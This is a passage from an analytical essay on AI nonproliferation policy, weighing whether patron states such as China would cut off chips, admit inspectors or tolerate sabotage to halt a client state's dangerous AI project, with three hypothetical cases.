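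Cutting off chips also becomes less effective the longer the patron waits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better hardware and methods for training across many sites to eventually remove the need for big data centres. A cut-off can't remove chips the client already has. Once the client has enough, outsiders would need heavy sanctions, sabotage or military force to stop the project. Heavy sanctions and war could bring down the government, so the second premise is probably false for an early project and closer to true for a late one.

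### Whether other powers need the patron's consent

China and Russia can veto Security Council sanctions, but much of what would stop an AI project doesn't require the Council's approval. American, Taiwanese and Dutch companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, and their governments can restrict exports without asking Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, since states that secured uranium could enforce rules and limit the spread of weapons. The comparison probably understates the importance of chips, because North Korea has its own uranium mines but can't make advanced chips. Israel and the United States also attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026 without Chinese or Russian consent, and neither China nor Russia fought to defend Iran.

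However, a patron can supply substitutes for what other countries withhold. In March 2026, two senior American officials said that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had been sending chipmaking tools to Iran's military for about a year and had almost certainly provided training. One said there was "no reason to believe that any of this has stopped" (Holland and Alper, 2026, *China’s top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military*). SMIC and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond. The officials spoke anonymously while their country was at war with Iran and trying to hold back China's chip industry, so they had a motive to promote the story.

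Even if the report is true, the tools may have no connection with AI. One of the officials said Iran could use them for any electronics that need chips. Making a processor for a missile is far easier than making one that can compete with Nvidia's. The report still suggests that American export controls may not keep chipmaking equipment out of Iran if China won't enforce a similar ban.

The patron could also host the work. If Iranian engineers trained a model in a data centre in China, American export controls on Iran would make little difference, and an attack on the machines would be an attack on a nuclear-armed power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if a rival seemed close to a decisive advantage, but a client's project would rarely look that threatening.

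Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers this case, because its ban on helping with prohibited research extends to hosting it. In the commentary's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would have to prevent their part of the work. But the rule would bind China only if China, as the patron, agreed to join, and it might refuse.

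A client state could get around a cooperating patron by renting computing power in another country. hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*, which summarises an analysis for 38 North, says that sanctions have limited North Korea's own AI infrastructure but that it could lease computing power from cloud companies. To prevent this, the cloud company would have to find out who its customer was.

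Force has limits too. Two wars on Iran destroyed known enrichment plants, but the IAEA still can't verify where the enriched uranium is. The files that contain a trained AI model can be copied, and they are much easier to hide than uranium. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips and might delay the project for years if nobody replaced them, but the attacker might never learn whether a copy of the model had survived. North Korea could also respond to an attack with nuclear weapons.

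Other powers can therefore slow or damage a client's project without its patron's help. They would probably need the patron's help with suppliers, smugglers and inspections to keep the project stopped and to know that it has stopped.

### Whether the patron wants the project to succeed

A patron might want a share of the results. Russia has already benefited from North Korean weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* says that North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian technical upgrades made them more accurate and less likely to fail in flight. The upgrades gave Russia better missiles to fire and North Korea help with its designs. A patron could benefit similarly from a client's AI project if, for example, the client's hackers stole research that the patron's engineers could use.

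The benefit to China would usually be small. Its companies are far ahead of anything North Korea or Iran is known to have, so it would learn little from their models. Russia is further behind and might be more tempted, but it has few chips to contribute.

A client could also provide a deniable site for the patron's own work. China has little reason to want one now, since it can train large models at home. It would have more reason if it signed a treaty like the MIRI draft, which would put its data centres under inspection. A data centre in a client state outside the treaty would have no inspectors, and Beijing could blame the client if anyone found it.

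The arms trade shows how such a denial might work. According to a letter by the American congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, Xi assured Trump in May 2026 that China was not involved in the Iran war, including through arms sales by private intermediaries. Two months later, Reuters published its disputed report of a missile sale to Iran through a Hong Kong company. If the report is right, Xi may have misled Trump, the deal may have come after the assurance, or the company may have acted without Xi's knowledge. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and would have the same trouble with a shipment of chips.

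A patron has good reasons not to put its best AI in a client's hands, however. Kim could copy the model or demand payment for keeping quiet. Beijing would find a dangerous system harder to supervise in Pyongyang than in China, and the site would be a tempting target for American sabotage. A secret laboratory under Chinese military guard might avoid some of these problems, but Beijing would find it harder to deny.

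In the worked example, the patron's benefit from the project has to be quite large to rule out a chip cut-off. Suppose the patron gets a benefit worth 60 if the project continues, which reduces N from 100 to a net 40. The cut-off still has the lower loss, 31.6 against 47.6 for mild pressure, but its advantage falls from 40 to 16, so a smaller chance of losing the client would cancel it. Leaving that chance aside, the patron would prefer to let the project continue only if the benefit exceeded all the harm the patron expected.

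To find out why a patron is refusing, the other powers could offer to drop all broad sanctions and any talk of regime change, and ask only for a chip cut-off they could verify. A patron that mainly feared its client's collapse should be willing to discuss that offer. If it refused, it might want the project's results, fear losing the client to a rival, or not believe in the danger. They would learn less if it refused only the verification, since China might have other secrets to protect at the same sites.

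### Three hypothetical cases

The table gives rough judgements of what a patron would accept in three invented cases. These judgements are inferences from the nuclear record and the present supply of chips, and they assume that governments fear superintelligence about as much as they seem to now.

| Demand on the patron | North Korea on Chinese chips | Iran on smuggled chips | An American ally's data centre |
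|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold supply | China probably would, without announcing it | China might arrest some smugglers | The United States probably would not |
| Admit or support inspectors | No | China might ask Iran to admit them, but would not punish a refusal | Perhaps, if China opened similar sites |
| Support broad sanctions | No | No | No |
| Tolerate sabotage or force | Sabotage perhaps, an open attack no | Yes in practice, though not by treaty | No |

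In the first case, North Korea is training a large model on several thousand Chinese chips. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) points out that resolution 2321 of November 2016 already prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with the country, so nobody would need a new vote that Russia could veto. The problem is enforcement, as Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports that North Korea has been bringing in graphics processors, the usual chips for AI work, for hacking and AI development.

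China has little to gain from this project and could end new chip deliveries without endangering Kim. It would have good reason to do so if it was confident that he would not retaliate by moving closer to Moscow. It would probably act quietly, as it has when it wanted to restrain him without humiliating him. It would not want inspectors to find out which Chinese companies had sold the chips, so Washington would have to take Beijing's word that the supply had stopped. If North Korea already had enough chips, China would have to choose, as it does with the warheads, between tolerating the project and applying pressure that might topple the regime.

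In the second case, Iran has smuggled in a thousand American-designed chips through front companies in Hong Kong and the Gulf. Chinese consent matters less here because if American or Israeli intelligence found the chips, either country could bomb them. Judging by their responses in 2025 and 2026, China and Russia would probably condemn the attack but not fight. However, Scher and colleagues are unsure that intelligence agencies could find a cluster of that size, and Iran could divide it among several buildings.

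To stop Iran from replacing lost chips, Beijing would have to police traders in Hong Kong and mainland China. If it refused, the more likely reasons would be indifference to the project or unwillingness to help Washington against Iran. Fear of the Iranian government's collapse would hardly explain a refusal, since losing a thousand chips would not bring the government down. China might do more if it got something in return, such as looser American controls on chip sales to Chinese companies.

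The third case reverses the roles. China believes that a data centre in a Gulf monarchy is close to producing a dangerous system, and asks Washington to shut it down. The United States would not need to worry that withholding chips would topple the monarchy, so it could put the regime's survival first and still agree. Its reasons for refusing would be that American companies had sold the chips and were using some of the machines, and that the project might keep the American side ahead. Washington might even regard the project as part of its own.

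China would have fewer ways to act alone than the United States has against Iran. It doesn't make most of the chips, and an open attack could kill Americans. China could conceivably launch the kind of cyberattack that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rivals, but a well-defended site might survive it.

An agreement would be most likely if the governments traded limits on their own clients' projects. In Coe and Vaynman's account of nuclear collusion, each superpower was willing to restrain its own side as long as the other did the same. If Washington refused to restrain a Gulf ally, Beijing would have less reason to cut off North Korea's chips, even if it could do so without endangering Kim.
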